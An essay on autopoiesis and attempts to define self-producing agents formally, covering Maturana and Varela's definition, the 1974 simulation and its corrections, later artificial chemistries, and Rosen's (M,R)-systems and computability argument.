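# Autopoiesis and formal definitions of agents

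## What Maturana and Varela meant by autopoiesis, 1970 to 1980

The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined the term autopoiesis, from the Greek for "self" and "production", in the early 1970s for what they took to be the defining feature of life. In their account, a living system is a network of processes that keeps producing the components that carry out those processes, and in doing so sets itself apart from its surroundings. Their standard example is the single cell. The idea matters for defining agents because something has to exist as a distinct thing before it can act on its own behalf, and autopoiesis is a proposal about how it can be distinct without anyone outside deciding its boundaries. The circular dependence between processes and components, called organisational closure, is now central to theories of autonomy and agency, though Rubin, Roli and colleagues,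 in *Genealogies of organizational closure*, find many different versions of it.

### What a list leaves out

Maturana was a neurobiologist who had worked on frog vision. In 1960 he returned to the University of Chile after six years abroad and began teaching biology to medical students, who repeatedly asked him what living systems had acquired when life began and had kept ever since. In the introduction to Maturana and Varela's *Autopoiesis and Cognition* (1980), he says he could not answer them. He could list reproduction, heredity, growth and response to stimuli, but he could not tell when the list was complete without already knowing what a living system was. Maturana and Varela also complain in the book that whenever somebody builds a system with the listed properties, people who do not want to call it alive think of another property.

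Beer, in *A Factory that Makes Itself*, calls this the characteristics answer to the question of what life is. He distinguishes it from the components answer, which lists the molecules and reactions that living things contain. The components answer is no better. If you burst a bacterium in a test tube, all its molecules remain in the tube, but the bacterium is gone. Whatever made it a living unit lay in how the molecules acted on one another.

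Maturana (1970), in *Biology of Cognition*, proposed that a cell's processes form a circle. A cell breaks down food for energy and uses that energy to build long molecules, including proteins. Some of those proteins are enzymes, which both the breaking down and the building require. He called this a circular organisation, and he declined on principle to define his terms, trusting that their use would make them clear. Varela told him that if the circular organisation sufficed to characterise living systems, it should be possible to express it more formally. Maturana agreed, but insisted that a complete description in words had to come first. The two wrote that description in 1972, and it became the second essay of the 1980 book. (The word *autopoiesis* came out of a friend's essay on Don Quixote, who hesitates between *praxis*, action, and *poiesis*, production.) The formal work of the following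 decades pursues the formalisation Varela wanted.

### The definition and its two clauses

The definition depends on a distinction between organisation and structure. For Maturana and Varela, the *organisation* of a system consists of the relations between components that must hold for it to be a system of that kind. Its *structure* consists of the actual components, with all their properties, and the actual relations between them that realise the organisation at a given moment. Many structures can realise the same organisation. A bacterium constantly takes up, breaks down and rebuilds molecules, so its structure keeps changing, but it remains a bacterium as long as the relations that make it one persist. If its structure can no longer realise those relations, it is no longer a bacterium. Maturana concedes in the 1980 introduction that the 1972 essay does not fully distinguish the two terms.

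Maturana and Varela call living systems "machines", meaning only that the relations between their parts explain them, without any vital force. An autopoietic machine is a network of processes that produce, transform and destroy components. These components must "continuously regenerate and realize the network of processes (relations) that produced them". They must also make the network a concrete unit in the space where they exist, by specifying the region in which it runs.

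A bacterium meets the regeneration clause roughly as follows. DNA helps determine which proteins the cell makes. Proteins help make nucleic acids, lipids, sugars, small molecules and more proteins. The small molecules help set the rates of all these reactions, so the state of the whole network affects each reaction in it. Maturana and Varela sort what the cell produces into three kinds of relations. Relations of constitution determine what lies next to what, relations of specificity determine which molecules are present, and relations of order determine sequence and speed. They accept assigning these to proteins, nucleic acids and metabolites respectively as a rough projection, but warn that the cell itself has no such division of labour. Constitution, for instance, occurs as much in the active site of an enzyme as in the membrane.

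Relations of production exist only while production is going on, so the definition, taken literally, implies that a frozen bacterium whose chemistry has stopped is not autopoietic until it thaws.

The cell membrane is the clearest example of the boundary clause. A bacterium's reactions make lipids, the lipids assemble into a membrane, and the membrane keeps enzymes and raw materials close enough together for the reactions to continue. Maturana and Varela use the clause to rule out autocatalytic reactions, in which a product speeds up its own formation. Such a reaction in a flask may maintain its own ingredients, but the flask determines where it takes place, and the reaction did not make the flask.

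A system that meets both clauses keeps its own organisation constant, so Maturana and Varela class it as a homeostatic machine, one that keeps some variable within limits. In *Autopoiesis Autonomy and Organizational Biology*, Bich and Arnellos object to readings that approach autopoiesis through the work of the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby, arguing that autopoiesis necessarily involves self-production and intrinsic instability. Unlike a thermostat, which is still a thermostat when switched off, a bacterium falls apart if it stops rebuilding itself.

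Maturana and Varela claim that autopoiesis in physical space is necessary and sufficient for life, anywhere in the universe and in any chemistry. They leave reproduction out of the definition of life because a unit has to exist before anything can copy it. Varela (1997), in *Patterns of Life*, adds that this priority is logical and need not be historical. Maturana and Varela also claim that nothing can be partly autopoietic. They argue that a unit that bounds itself either exists or does not, so the first such system cannot have formed gradually. This argument holds only if being a unit is itself a yes-or-no matter, and anyone who wants to measure autopoiesis on a scale has to reject that premise.

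### A factory that makes cars

A car factory is also a network of production processes, but the cars it makes don't replace or repair any part of the factory. Maturana and Varela call such machines *allopoietic* because they produce something other than themselves. Their own example is the car, whose parts are made by processes unrelated to how the car runs. They also consider the crystal, which is a unit because of how its components are arranged in space. In an autopoietic system, the production network keeps changing the arrangement of the components.

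An observer sets the boundaries of an allopoietic machine, such as a factory, by deciding what counts as its input and output and whether the car park belongs to it. An autopoietic machine sets its own boundaries by operating. This much follows from the definition, but Maturana and Varela also say that autopoietic machines have no inputs or outputs. They accept that a bacterium takes in sugar and lets out waste. The diagram at the front of their book has arrows across the cell boundary, which the caption explains as the system's necessary material openness. But they deny that the sugar determines how the cell responds. The sugar disturbs the cell, and the cell's own structure determines what happens next, which may differ between a starved bacterium and a well-fed one. An observer can still treat the sugar as input and the resulting change in swimming as output, but this describes the bacterium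 as an allopoietic part of some larger system and leaves out how it keeps itself going.

Varela calls the property behind this *operational closure*, a term he credits to his own 1979 work. A network is operationally closed when every process in it depends on other processes in the network and enables others in turn. The bacterium's enzyme production belongs to such a network, but the pond's sugar supply does not, because it enables the network without depending on it. Closure is a weaker condition than autopoiesis, which also requires that the processes be processes of production and that the network make its own boundary. The 1980 book describes the nervous system as a closed network, in which the activity of neurons leads to more activity of neurons, but neurons do not produce one another. A formal model can easily capture closure without capturing production or the self-made boundary.

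### Coupling and cognition

If a bacterium's structure determines how it responds, its surroundings can only trigger changes in it. These changes accumulate, so two bacteria that start out alike can end up with different structures if they meet different disturbances. Maturana and Varela call a history *structural coupling* when a system and its medium repeatedly trigger structural changes in each other while the system keeps its organisation. Non-living things can also be structurally coupled. A leather shoe and the foot inside it shape each other, and the shoe remains a shoe. A living system must keep its autopoietic organisation through these changes, or it disintegrates.

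A system's *cognitive domain* is the set of all interactions it can undergo without losing its organisation. A bacterium's includes contact with sugar and moderate changes of temperature. It excludes boiling water, because the bacterium cannot compensate for the effect, and spoken words, because they presumably have no effect on it. The domain depends on the system's structure, so it differs between kinds of bacteria and changes over the life of each bacterium.

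Maturana meant the word "cognitive" literally. He had already written in 1970 that "living as a process is a process of cognition", and that this holds for organisms with and without a nervous system. He defined a cognitive system as one whose organisation defines a domain in which it can act with relevance to its own maintenance, and cognition as acting in that domain. When a bacterium absorbs a molecule and an enzyme acts on it, that is cognition in his sense. A nervous system widens the range of things an organism can interact with, but it does not create cognition. Maturana also wrote of prediction. Each internal state of the cell leads to the next only if certain conditions recur, so the organisation implies that they will, and the system breaks down when they don't. This "prediction" is a fact about what the organisation needs, not a forecast made by the bacterium, and it concerns classes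 of events (some sugar or other) rather than particular ones.

Varela illustrates the link between self-production and cognition with sucrose. Sucrose is food only in relation to a bacterium that swims towards more of it and can use it to sustain itself. Without the bacterium, the sugar gradient and its chemistry would remain, but the sugar would not be food. Varela therefore distinguishes the *environment*, which an observer can describe without mentioning the bacterium, from the bacterium's *world*, which exists only together with the bacterium.

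The 1970 and 1972 texts define cognition slightly differently. Under the 1970 definition, an interaction has to matter to the system's upkeep, while under the 1972 definition the system only has to survive it. A slight jolt that makes no difference to a bacterium's metabolism therefore meets the later definition but not the earlier one. This difference left room for the dispute over whether autopoiesis is enough for cognition.

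### The observer

Maturana wrote that "Anything said is said by an observer", and he meant this as a restriction on biology. An observer can see an organism and its surroundings at once and relate them to each other, which the organism cannot do. Maturana and Varela infer that purpose, function, information and regulation are relations drawn by observers, not processes in the cell, and they conclude that living systems are "purposeless systems". Suppose that A acts on B, B then acts on C, and less D gets made as a result. An observer who sees the whole sequence will say that A controls the production of D, but only the successive contacts occur in the cell. Similarly, "it swims up the gradient in order to feed" is an observer's summary of an earlier and a later state.

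The claim that a bacterium sets its own boundary is hard to reconcile with the idea that every unit exists because an observer distinguishes it from a background. Maturana and Varela reply that a distinction is a procedure, that things other than observers can carry it out, and that an autopoietic system carries it out on itself. The observer then has to find the boundary the system makes, and an observer who draws a different one is talking about a different unit. This is a decent answer for a cell, which has a membrane that one can see and prod. It is much less help to someone who has only a table of variables and must work out which of them belong together.

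Varela's vocabulary also changed. By 1997 he was writing about significance from the bacterium's perspective, while insisting that he implied no teleology. In the 1972 essay, most of that language would have counted as the observer's description.

### The six-point test

Two years after the essay, Varela, Maturana and Uribe (1974), in *Autopoiesis*, turned the definition into a test and presented a computer simulation of a minimal case. Whitaker (2001), in *Autopoiesis Checklist*, gives the test in the paper's wording and remarks that its brevity does not make it clear. The test is a list of questions to ask in order, stopping at the first "no".

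1. Can one identify the boundaries of the thing by interacting with it? If not, there is nothing to describe. A bank of mist that thins out in every direction fails here.
2. Does it have components? This excludes an unanalysable whole, such as an electron, as far as physicists know.
3. Is it a mechanistic system, in the sense that its components' properties allow relations which determine how those components interact and change? Whitaker's gloss is that the thing must be what it is because of how its parts relate, and not simply because of what each part is like. A drawer of odds and ends has components and goes no further.
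4. Do the components at the boundary form it through their own preferences for certain neighbours and their own interactions? A bacterium's lipids line up because of their chemistry. The edge of a nature reserve is where somebody drew it on a map. In such a case, the paper objects, "you are determining its boundaries, not the unity itself".
5. Do the interactions of the system's components produce the components of the boundary, either out of earlier components or out of material that has come in through the boundary? The flask goes out at this point. So does a virus, because the host cell makes its coat.
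6. Does the same hold for all the other components? There is an exception for a component that nothing in the system produces, provided it is permanent and necessary for producing others. A bubble of membrane that makes its own skin around idle contents fails.

Read literally, the sixth point contradicts itself. The sentence that states when a system passes allows a permanent catalyst that nothing in the system makes, and the simulation needs that allowance to pass. The sentence that states when a system fails excludes any unit with a component that its other components did not produce, so a system with such a catalyst both passes and fails. That sentence also excludes any unit with a component that takes no part in producing others, and a molecule of waste on its way out of a bacterium seems to be such a component.

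### Three words left to define

The problem with waste goes away if waste is not a component, but that requires saying what a component is. Maturana and Varela define components by their role in the autopoiesis, so one cannot list the components before testing whether a system is autopoietic. It is unclear, for example, whether the water in a bacterium is a component, since the cell needs it but most of it came from outside. The choice is even more open in a computer model, where a component could be a single grid square or a pattern spread over several squares.

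"Production" is just as loosely defined. The fifth point allows both transforming material and joining it together. If joining counts as production, a crystal that grows by adding atoms at its surface comes uncomfortably close to producing its own boundary. If it doesn't, a formal definition needs a rule that distinguishes making a thing from moving it into place, and there is no obvious rule for this in a model without chemistry.

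The 1980 wording defines the boundary in terms of topology, or what is next to what in a space, and seems hard to satisfy without a membrane or something that does the same job in space. Varela's 1997 wording requires only a distinguishable unity in the domain where the components exist, which leaves room for a boundary between sets of variables without a physical membrane.

Most attempts to define these terms formally use one of three mathematical settings. A *dynamical system* is a set of possible states and a rule for how the state changes. If the state x changes continuously in time, the rule takes the form dx/dt = f(x). A *cellular automaton* is a grid of cells, each of which changes at every time step by the same rule, based on the states of its neighbours. A *Markov chain* is a random process whose next state depends only on its present state, so a starting state and the probabilities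 of moving from each state to each other state describe it completely.

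## The first computer model of autopoiesis and its corrections, 1974 to 2004

Varela, Maturana and Uribe wrote their simulation to show autopoiesis arising from separate parts and operating in a system simpler than any known cell. The program resembles a cellular automaton, except that its particles move around the grid. Researchers later called such programs artificial chemistries, because some of their elements represent molecules and some of their rules represent reactions between them.

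### The algorithm

Each position on a rectangular grid is either empty or holds a particle of substrate, catalyst or link. A run starts with one or more catalysts, and substrate fills every other position. Battle, in *Artificial Life as Controlled Disequilibrium*, writes the reactions as chemical equations, with K for catalyst, S for substrate, L for a link and Lₙ for a chain of n links:

- Production: K + 2S → K + L
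- Decay: L → 2S
- Bonding: Lₙ + L → Lₙ₊₁

A catalyst can make a link from two substrate particles that lie next to it and next to each other, at most once per time step. Because two particles become one, this leaves a hole that other substrate can move into. A link can bond with at most two others, and its two bonds must meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. Links therefore form unbranched chains that can close into rings.

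In each time step, the program moves substrate into neighbouring holes, then moves the free links, then the catalysts, all in random directions. Production and decay follow. Heavier particles push lighter ones aside, so a catalyst can displace a free link and both can displace substrate. Bonded links don't move. Substrate can pass through a wall one link thick, but catalysts and free links cannot. Most of the later behaviour depends on this difference, because a closed ring lets substrate in and keeps in both the catalyst and the links it makes.

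Every link has the same chance of decaying in each step, so a longer wall fails more often. Varela and colleagues report that this chance must be below about 0.01 for any structure to last, and that a ring needs roughly ten links to have any space inside. At 0.01, a ten-link ring loses a link about once every ten steps.

### A membrane closes, breaks and closes again

Battle follows one run of a program based on this algorithm. At step 1 the catalyst turns two substrate particles into a link, and by step 3 the first bonds have formed. At step 8 the chain is still open, because a bond between the topmost link and the link directly below it would make too sharp an angle. By step 16 that lower link has decayed, and only its decay allows the remaining links to bond again and form a closed membrane around the catalyst.

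The 1974 paper also has printouts that follow a membrane after it has closed. Substrate keeps drifting in and the catalyst keeps making links, which build up inside because they cannot get out. When a link in the membrane decays, it leaves a gap. A free link may drift into the gap and bond with the loose ends before the catalyst escapes. After enough of these repairs, the membrane may contain none of its original links but still form a closed ring around a catalyst. Varela and colleagues add that stopping every process at such a moment would leave a crystal rather than an autopoietic unit.

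### The rule nobody had written down

In the 1990s Barry McMullin, of Dublin City University, set out to rebuild the program on a newer simulation system called Swarm. In *Computational Autopoiesis* (1997), he reports significant discrepancies in the published algorithm, including some between the algorithm and the results printed with it. For example, the 1974 text describes decaying links as turning back into substrate, but the numbered step for decay only removes the link. A program that followed that step literally would slowly run out of substrate.

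Varela let McMullin publish some old, previously unpublished documentation and FORTRAN IV source code. McMullin checked the printed results against this code and found an interaction missing from every published description of the model. This interaction, which McMullin and Varela call chain-based bond inhibition, stops free links from bonding with one another close to a chain. They judge it critical to producing autopoiesis at all.

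Without the rule, repair fails because bonded links cannot move. The links inside a membrane sit close together, so they soon bond with their neighbours. When a link in the membrane then decays, the cell may hold plenty of links but none that can travel to the gap. With the rule, links near the membrane stay free until a gap opens.

So for more than twenty years, nobody could have reproduced the standard demonstration of autopoiesis from its own description. The 1974 paper lists specific interactions, ways of linking, mobility and decay as the properties its components needed, but it omits a rule that restricts linking in order to preserve mobility. The rule looks like a programmer's fix, and the verbal definition of autopoiesis gives no reason to expect it.

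McMullin's new program, SCL (for substrate, catalyst, link), kept only the general chemistry of the original algorithm. Its cells were still fragile, so McMullin and Gross (2001), in *Towards the Implementation of Evolving Autopoietic Artificial Agents*, modified the model to make them last longer.

### The catalyst that nothing makes

A closed ring in the model meets the first five points of the six-point test. It has an identifiable boundary made of links, which bond by their own rules and are formed from material that entered through the boundary. Nothing in the model produces the catalyst, so the ring meets the sixth point only because Varela and colleagues made an exception for permanent, necessary components.

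Von Kamp (2002), in *Self-reproducing entities in an artificial chemistry*, a doctoral thesis that McMullin supervised, suggests that they added the exception to accommodate the catalyst, and rejects the exception. A real cell also depends on things it cannot make, such as ions, but von Kamp counts these as ingredients of components, while the catalyst is a whole component and makes the only important production process possible. If the exception stood, mitochondria would come close to being autopoietic, though they import most of their enzymes from the surrounding cell.

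Von Kamp finds it strange to try to save the model by not counting the catalyst as a component and treating the membrane alone as the autopoietic system, because the system would then exclude the process that produces it. I think that is right, and a further difficulty is that the catalyst has little need of the membrane.

 

Battle reran the three reactions in continuous space, with 500 substrate particles, and counted an average of 12.46 links over half an hour. Without the bonding rule, no membrane could form, and the average rose to 17.56. The membrane obstructs the substrate and slows link production. It keeps links near the places that will need repair, but the catalyst doesn't need it to make links.

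Von Kamp also objects that a ring with a gap has no boundary, and so fails the first and fourth points. On this view, the old cell ends when the wall breaks, and a new one begins if the wall closes. Maturana and Varela also required autopoiesis to be uninterrupted. But the systems theorist Milan Zeleny, who worked with a similar program in the 1970s, considered the opening and closing a natural rhythm of the cell. Von Kamp admits that requiring a constantly intact wall is very conservative. A more lenient test would need limits on the size and duration of gaps, which the six points don't include.

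### Cells that also divide

Von Kamp's extension of SCL removes both objections. In it, catalysts make more catalysts, and new links enter a closed membrane before it breaks. The membrane grows and eventually splits, so the cells reproduce. Von Kamp concludes that these cells, unlike the original ones, are autopoietic.

Naoaki Ono and Takashi Ikegami had already obtained dividing cells in a model with more realistic chemistry, which they published in 1999 and developed further in 2000. In the 1999 version, as von Kamp describes it, each grid position can hold many particles, which repel or attract one another. A particle is more likely to move or react when this lowers its energy. The catalyst uses food particles to make both copies of itself and membrane particles. Catalyst and membrane particles eventually decay into waste, which the program replaces with fresh food at a set rate.

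These rules turn an even mixture into clusters of catalyst separated by thin films of membrane particles. Food passes in through the films and waste passes out, but the catalyst stays inside. A cluster that takes in food grows until it divides, and the strength of the repulsion between membrane particles affects the films' flexibility and the cells' shapes. The film is held together by forces between particles, without bonds, which is much closer to how lipids behave than the chains of 1974. Since the cell also makes its own catalyst, von Kamp counts it as clearly autopoietic.

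### Why a working model is not a criterion

These programs show that simple local rules, without any instruction to build a cell, can produce a closed boundary that persists while its parts are replaced. They also reveal requirements that the verbal definition leaves out, most obviously bond inhibition. McMullin's 2004 review, *30 Years of Computational Autopoiesis*, calls the idea and its computer versions very fruitful and traces them to John von Neumann's work on automata that evolve. The open problems McMullin lists include how fine-grained and coarse-grained models relate to each other, and how both relate to "wet" artificial life, which uses real chemicals.

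In 1974, Varela and colleagues proposed a laboratory experiment with a liposome, or lipid bubble, whose lipids form only under the conditions inside it. Von Kamp describes a related result that Bachmann and colleagues published in 1991. They made micelles, droplets surrounded by a single layer of surfactant, in which a reaction at the surface turned octanol into more surfactant. The droplets grew until they became unstable and divided.

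None of this gives a procedure for finding an autopoietic system in a world that somebody else has built. In SCL, the programmer has labelled some particles "link" and knows that a ring of them is a boundary. In Ono and Ikegami's model, the membrane is wherever membrane particles predominate, and an observer has to decide what counts as predominating. People who agree on every rule of the 1974 model still disagree about whether its cells are autopoietic, because they read "component" and "produced" differently. Gaul (2025), in *Biological Organisation and Viability*, writes that researchers still need to develop rigorous theories of autopoiesis for specific models.

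Battle proposes that a more general sign of artificial life is a stable equilibrium different from the one the same chemistry reaches without a boundary. To test its stability, Battle replaced the moving particles with rate equations and wrote the membrane in by hand. The number of links settled at about 6.6 regardless of how much substrate was outside. This stability follows from the formula chosen for the inflow, 1/(L + 1), where L is the number of links, which does not include the amount outside. Setting this inflow equal to the loss of substrate through decay gives L(L + 1) = 50, and hence L ≈ 6.6. Applying the proposal to other systems would also require knowing which rule to delete and which particles to count.

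### Autopoiesis without a membrane

All these models have a wall that encloses a space. McMullin (2000), in *Some remarks on autocatalysis and autopoiesis*, roughly characterised autopoiesis as "collective autocatalysis plus spatial individuation". Collective autocatalysis means that the members of a chemical network speed up one another's production, so that the network makes more of itself. As an informal test of spatial individuation, McMullin suggested putting two identical systems side by side and seeing whether they remain two. He doubted that the 1974 cells would pass, since neighbouring cells would tend to merge.

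In *Autocatalysis, Autopoiesis, and the Opportunity Cost of Individuality*, Kliska and Nehaniv (2024) applied this test to systems with no inside. Their particles move in three dimensions and bond into small branching networks. A hub particle can turn two food particles into a connector, and it can consume two connectors bonded to it to become two hubs. Hubs and connectors both decay back into food. Every particle touches the surroundings, and two networks can pass through each other, so there is no enclosing surface. The system produces all its catalysts except the hubs that start the run.

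Each experiment began with 1,000 food particles, one red hub and one blue hub. Hubs pass their colour to whatever they make. The colours have no effect on the reactions and only let the experimenters see where each particle came from.

| Bonding allowed | Networks at the end | Share of all mass in use | Colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks can fuse and pick up loose connectors | One dominant network that keeps breaking and rejoining | 97% | Mixed |
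| Networks can only pick up loose connectors | About 65, averaging 4.3 particles | 81% | Hubs pure, connectors mixed |
| Neither | About 54, averaging 3.7 particles | 61% | Pure |

With both routes blocked, a network can incorporate only connectors that its own hubs have just made. Kliska and Nehaniv call this a *metabolic boundary*, meaning that the available reactions determine what can become part of the network, without a wall or an identifying label. A drawback is that the network cannot salvage working parts from outside, so it must wait for them to decay and then rebuild them.

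This is a good counterexample to the claim that self-producing individuals need a membrane. It is a weaker counterexample to the claim that they need space, since bonds hold each network together in one place. The experimenters also decided in advance to count particles connected by bonds as a network if they include a hub. Kliska and Nehaniv concede that if connectors count as food, the networks in the second experiment are autopoietic too, so the verdict again depends on what one calls a component. The figures come from sample runs in which both colours survived, so they illustrate the disadvantage of individuality but don't show how much it varies.

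### Self-production as updating a memory

Connor and Defant (2026), in *The Minary Primitive of Computational Autopoiesis*, do away with particles and physical space. Their system, Minary, consists of several "perspectives", such as an artist and a technician, that respond to signals on various "semantic dimensions", such as colour grading. (Autopoetic, Connor's company, supported the work, and a patent is pending.)

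In the simplest case, one dimension comes up at a time. Perspective i has a fixed competency cᵢ on that dimension and a stored adjustment Δᵢ, which starts at zero. When a signal x arrives, the response is

Rᵢ = x − cᵢ + Δᵢ.

The system averages the responses of all the perspectives and subtracts each perspective's own response from the average. Writing c̄ and Δ̄ for the average competency and adjustment, the difference is

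dᵢ = (cᵢ − c̄) − (Δᵢ − Δ̄).

The signal drops out because it was the same in every response. The new adjustment is (1 − α)Δᵢ + αdᵢ, where α is a small step size such as 0.02. Connor and Defant prove that the adjustments converge to a stable probability distribution, and that their long-run averages depend only on the competencies and on how many dimensions come up at once. In the simplest case, each average is (cᵢ − c̄)/2, so two perspectives with competencies of 0.9 and 0.5 have average adjustments of +0.1 and −0.1.

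Connor and Defant count this continual recomputation of Δ as self-production. They argue that Δ must come from either the signal or the system's internal dynamics, and because the signal cancels, it must come from the dynamics. They anticipate the objection that updating numbers is not like making proteins, and reply that the components of a computational system are its states. They add that no running program makes its own code or hardware, so requiring this would rule out computational autopoiesis by definition.

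But the 1974 model does more than update a number, even though it doesn't build a computer. Its links are also only states of a program, yet they decay, and other simulated parts have to replace them or the cell falls apart. In Minary, the adjustments for a dimension stay as they are when that dimension doesn't come up. Nothing in Minary produces the perspectives or their competencies, which generate Δ, so most of the system has the same problem as the 1974 model's catalyst, which the model doesn't produce. Connor and Defant's standard also seems to admit a program that moves a stored number a little closer to 7 every second and adds it to whatever the user types. The stored number depends only on the program's own dynamics, and the output responds to the user, but few people would say that the program makes itself.

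## Rosen's algebra of self-production and whether it can be computed

Theoretical biologists were arguing about whether a computer could reproduce a self-making system long before Minary. The argument goes back to Robert Rosen, who began publishing an algebraic theory of the cell in 1958, as a graduate student. His teacher, the physicist Nicolas Rashevsky, had spent years applying physics to cell division and nerve activity, and had decided that such models would never together describe a whole organism. Rosen therefore ignored what cells are made of and described only how their activities depend on one another. He worked on the theory until his death in 1998, almost entirely independently of Maturana and Varela.

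### Metabolism, repair and replication

Rosen distinguished materials from the components that transform them. *Autopoietic and (M,R) systems* (Letelier, Marín and Mpodozis, 2003) gives the example of hexokinase, an enzyme that transfers a phosphate from ATP (the cell's energy carrier) to glucose and comes out unchanged. Here the enzyme is the component, and glucose and ATP are the materials. Enzymes don't last, so the cell also needs something that replaces them. Rosen called this replacement "repair" and the whole an (M,R)-system, for metabolism and repair.

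He later condensed the thousands of reactions in a cell into three maps:

- Metabolism, f, turns materials a into products b, so f(a) = b.
- Repair, Φ, uses the products to yield the metabolism, so Φ(b) = f.
- Replication, β, uses the metabolism to yield the repair map, so β(f) = Φ.

If A is the set of possible materials, B the set of possible products, and H(X, Y) the set of permitted maps from X to Y, the three maps form a chain:

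A → B → H(A, B) → H(B, H(A, B))

The arrows are f, Φ and β, in that order. "Replication" is a misleading name because here it means renewing the repair system, not producing offspring.

Something must now make β, and something else must make that, apparently without end. Rosen avoided this regress by getting β from the products the cell already has. Given a fixed product b, each permitted repair map yields some metabolism. If no two repair maps yield the same metabolism, then the metabolism determines which repair map produced it, and β is the map from the metabolism back to that repair map. It depends only on b, which the metabolism makes, so the cell needs no further producer.

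Rosen called the result *closure to efficient causation*, taking the term "efficient cause" from Aristotle. One answer to "why does b exist?" is "because of a", the material cause, and another is "because of f", the efficient cause. In physics, the question "why f?" ends at a law of nature. In an organism, f, Φ and β all have efficient causes inside the organism. Food still comes from outside, but the organism makes everything that does the producing. The 1974 model fails this test because nothing in it produces its catalyst. *Closure to Efficient Causation, Computability and Artificial Life* (Cárdenas, Letelier and colleagues, 2010) reports that biologists dispute how Rosen derived the closure and what he inferred from it, but not that organisms must make their own catalysts.

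### A cell with two foods

A very small cell shows where the derivation is weak. It can take in two foods, a₁ and a₂, and make two products, b₁ and b₂. It has two possible metabolisms. The straight one, s, turns a₁ into b₁ and a₂ into b₂, and the crossed one, c, turns a₁ into b₂ and a₂ into b₁. There are four conceivable repair maps:

| Repair map | Metabolism it yields from b₁ | Metabolism it yields from b₂ |
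|---|---|---|
| Φ₁ | s | c |
| Φ₂ | c | s |
| Φ₃ | s | s |
| Φ₄ | c | c |

A cell with metabolism s turns the food a₁ into b₁. Both Φ₁ and Φ₃ yield s from b₁, so b₁ and s don't determine the repair map, and β doesn't exist. If the cell's chemistry permits only Φ₁ and Φ₂, then b₁ and s determine Φ₁, which yields s from b₁, so the loop closes. But it closes only on a₁. Given a₂, the same cell makes b₂, from which Φ₁ yields c, and c replaces s as the metabolism. If the chemistry permits only Φ₃ and Φ₄, a cell with s and Φ₃ closes its loop on either food.

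Whether replication works therefore depends on which repair maps the chemistry permits, and the chain of maps doesn't determine that. With m metabolisms and n products there are mⁿ conceivable repair maps, and replication works only if the chemistry permits at most m of them. Letelier and colleagues concede that this condition is seldom met. *An applied mathematician's perspective on Rosennean Complexity* (2017) goes further and argues that the replication map doesn't follow from the architecture at all, and is better treated as a postulate about living things. That seems right. It makes closure an assumption about cells that biologists can check, whereas Rosen had presented it as a consequence of metabolism and repair.

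If f stands roughly for enzymes and Φ for nucleic acids, then β(f) = Φ means that the cell makes nucleic acids out of enzymes. Mossio, Longo and Stewart (2009), in *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation*, find this biologically implausible and would let replication draw on whatever resources the cell has. They also report that Letelier, Soto-Andrade and colleagues (2006), in *Organizational invariance and metabolic closure*, gave the replication map explicitly for an arithmetical example but, by their own admission, failed to do so for a simple metabolism.

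### Autopoietic systems as a special case

Letelier, Marín and Mpodozis argue that every autopoietic system is an (M,R)-system, but not every (M,R)-system is autopoietic. Autopoietic systems are operationally closed, so each of their processes results from components that other processes made. In Rosen's terms, the components are the material causes of a process and the configuration of the network is its efficient cause. Since the network produces its own configuration, every efficient cause is internal. An (M,R)-system is also operationally closed, because f, Φ and its products specify one another. But nothing in Rosen's diagram produces a boundary, and a purely mathematical object can satisfy the diagram without being alive.

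The second step is solid. The two-food cell, for example, satisfies the equations but has no inside. The first step is more of a translation than a proof. It treats "the configuration of the network" as one efficient cause, whereas Rosen has three maps with different roles. Letelier and colleagues themselves say that researchers must first settle, among other issues, what Φ corresponds to in autopoietic theory. They also suggest that the two classes may coincide for systems made of molecules, since a real (M,R)-system might not hold together without a boundary.

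Maturana and Varela's boundary clause is the biggest thing missing from the larger class. Mossio and colleagues' rough reading counts the cell membrane as part of f, because it keeps reactants from diffusing away. This makes the membrane one of the producers, but the algebra still doesn't represent which things are next to each other or which side of the membrane they are on. The algebra also leaves out rates, quantities and decay. It includes no history of disturbance by an environment, so it doesn't represent structural coupling either. Rosen left out time deliberately, because he wanted to describe what stays the same for as long as the organism lives.

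### Rosen's case against computable models

In *Life Itself* (1991), Rosen argued that no system closed to efficient causation has a computable model. His standard for computability is the Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape by fixed rules. A function is *simulable* if some Turing machine halts with the correct value for every input.

As Mossio and colleagues reconstruct the proof, Rosen assumes for contradiction that a closed system has a simulable model. Its parts must then be "fractionable", meaning that each occurrence of a part in the model corresponds to a physically separate state. But f occurs both as a producer and as a product. If the two are separated, the producer needs its own producer, which must in turn be separated from its product, and so on without end. The model can therefore never be completed, so a closed system has no simulable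 model.

Letelier, Marín and Mpodozis argue that autopoietic systems are (M,R)-systems, so if (M,R)-systems aren't computable, autopoietic systems aren't either. They cite the 1974 simulation's reliance on an undocumented bond-inhibition rule as support. This is weak evidence, since the rule was in the code and an ordinary computer ran it.

The two-food cell is also a problem for Rosen's claim, because each of its maps is a table with two rows, and any computer can look up a row. If the claim holds for this cell, it must be about how the maps come to exist, not about computing them.

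Much of the regress disappears once the model includes time. Today's enzymes make the products from which the cell makes tomorrow's enzymes, so nothing has to exist before itself. In *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025), Abramsky, Banzhaf and colleagues argue more generally that such paradoxes become processes when they unfold in time. They attribute Rosen's remark that "life is not an algorithm" to his restricting himself to formal tools whose results are timeless. In *Self-organisation, (M, R)–systems and enactive cognitive science* (2023), Korbak says Rosen's argument assumes that one can model living systems as unchanging in time and as independent of their material, and that enactivists, who hold that organisms bring forth their worlds by acting in them, should reject both assumptions.

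### Three programs that write one another

Mossio, Longo and Stewart answer Rosen with a construction. They use the lambda calculus, a formal language from the 1930s in which any function can take any other function, or itself, as its input. It computes exactly what Turing machines compute. Writing fA for f applied to A, and letting B serve as both the product and the replication map, they have three equations:

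- fA = B
- ΦB = f
- Bf = Φ

Substituting the first into the third gives Φ = (fA)f. Putting that into the second gives

f = ((fA)f)(fA).

The unknown f is on both sides, so the task is to find something that a certain function leaves unchanged. The function is G = λx.((xA)x)(xA), which takes any x and returns the expression after the dot. The lambda calculus has an operator that finds such a fixed point for every function:

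Y = λy.(λx.y(xx))(λx.y(xx)).

The self-application xx regenerates the whole expression each time, so YG = G(YG). Setting f = YG then determines B and Φ, so a finite string of symbols satisfies all of Rosen's equations. Rosen's own proof used a slightly different loop, in which f makes both B and Φ, but the same method solves it.

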